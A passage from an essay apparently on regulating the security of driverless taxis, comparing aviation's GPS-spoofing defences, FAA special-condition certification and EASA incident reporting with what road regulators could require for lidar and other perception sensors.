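Aircraft crews also have more time to respond. An airliner in cruise covers about 15 kilometres in a minute, but controllers keep other aircraft well away, so the crew can usually spend that minute working out what is wrong. The taxi has little more than a second to detect a pedestrian at a crossing. The difference is smaller during landing, when the aircraft is low and the crew is busy. Unlike an aircraft in flight, the taxi can stop, and slowing down before every crossing gives it some of the extra time a pilot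 has at altitude.

Aviation's use of an independent backup carries over well to positioning in autonomous vehicles. Inertial sensors need no outside signal, so a spoofer can't reach them by radio, and an autonomous taxi can compare their estimate with the satellite position just as a flight crew does. The approach works poorly for perception, because any sensor that detects pedestrians has to receive something from the street, and anyone who can change what is in the street can influence what the sensor receives.

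Aviation's record is also weaker evidence about adaptive attackers than its size suggests. Most airliners that receive false signals seem to be unintended targets of wartime spoofing, and the people transmitting have little reason to study how a particular crew or aircraft responds. An attacker who wanted to crash an airliner might wait for bad weather and time the false position for the final approach. Thousands of safe flights through interference don't show that an aircraft would survive such an attack.

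Approval before service is easier to copy. Under special conditions, according to GAO, the manufacturer gives the FAA a risk assessment, FAA engineers study the design, and the FAA approves the test plans and reviews the results before certifying the aircraft. H.R. 7390 would instead let car manufacturers certify themselves. An official who had to approve the test plan for the taxi's lidar could ask why the testers had spent two days when the safety case gave attackers three months. The FAA estimates that processing a special condition takes about 170 hours of its own time, so 68 of them took roughly 11,600 hours over ten years, or little more than half of one person's working year annually. That excludes the much larger job of reviewing each aircraft, but it suggests that a road regulator would have time to write security conditions for individual driving systems. The main obstacle is how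 often software changes. A taxi developer may retrain its detector every month, and a full review each time would delay safety fixes as well as new features, so the regulator would have to review only changes that affect perception.

Mandatory reporting should be the easiest practice to adopt. EASA expects an operator to report security incidents to the aircraft's designer, who must tell the authority if the aircraft could be unsafe. The designer must also assess threats that earlier assessments did not foresee and warn operators when one is unacceptable. In Latvia, the authorities analyse every case of GPS interference and pass it to EASA, even though they consider flights safe. UL 4600 has no equivalent duty to tell anyone outside the company. If driverless taxi operators had to report unexplained disagreements between sensors to a national regulator, a company could learn that somebody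 was deceiving a particular model of lidar at a crossing before its own taxis got there.
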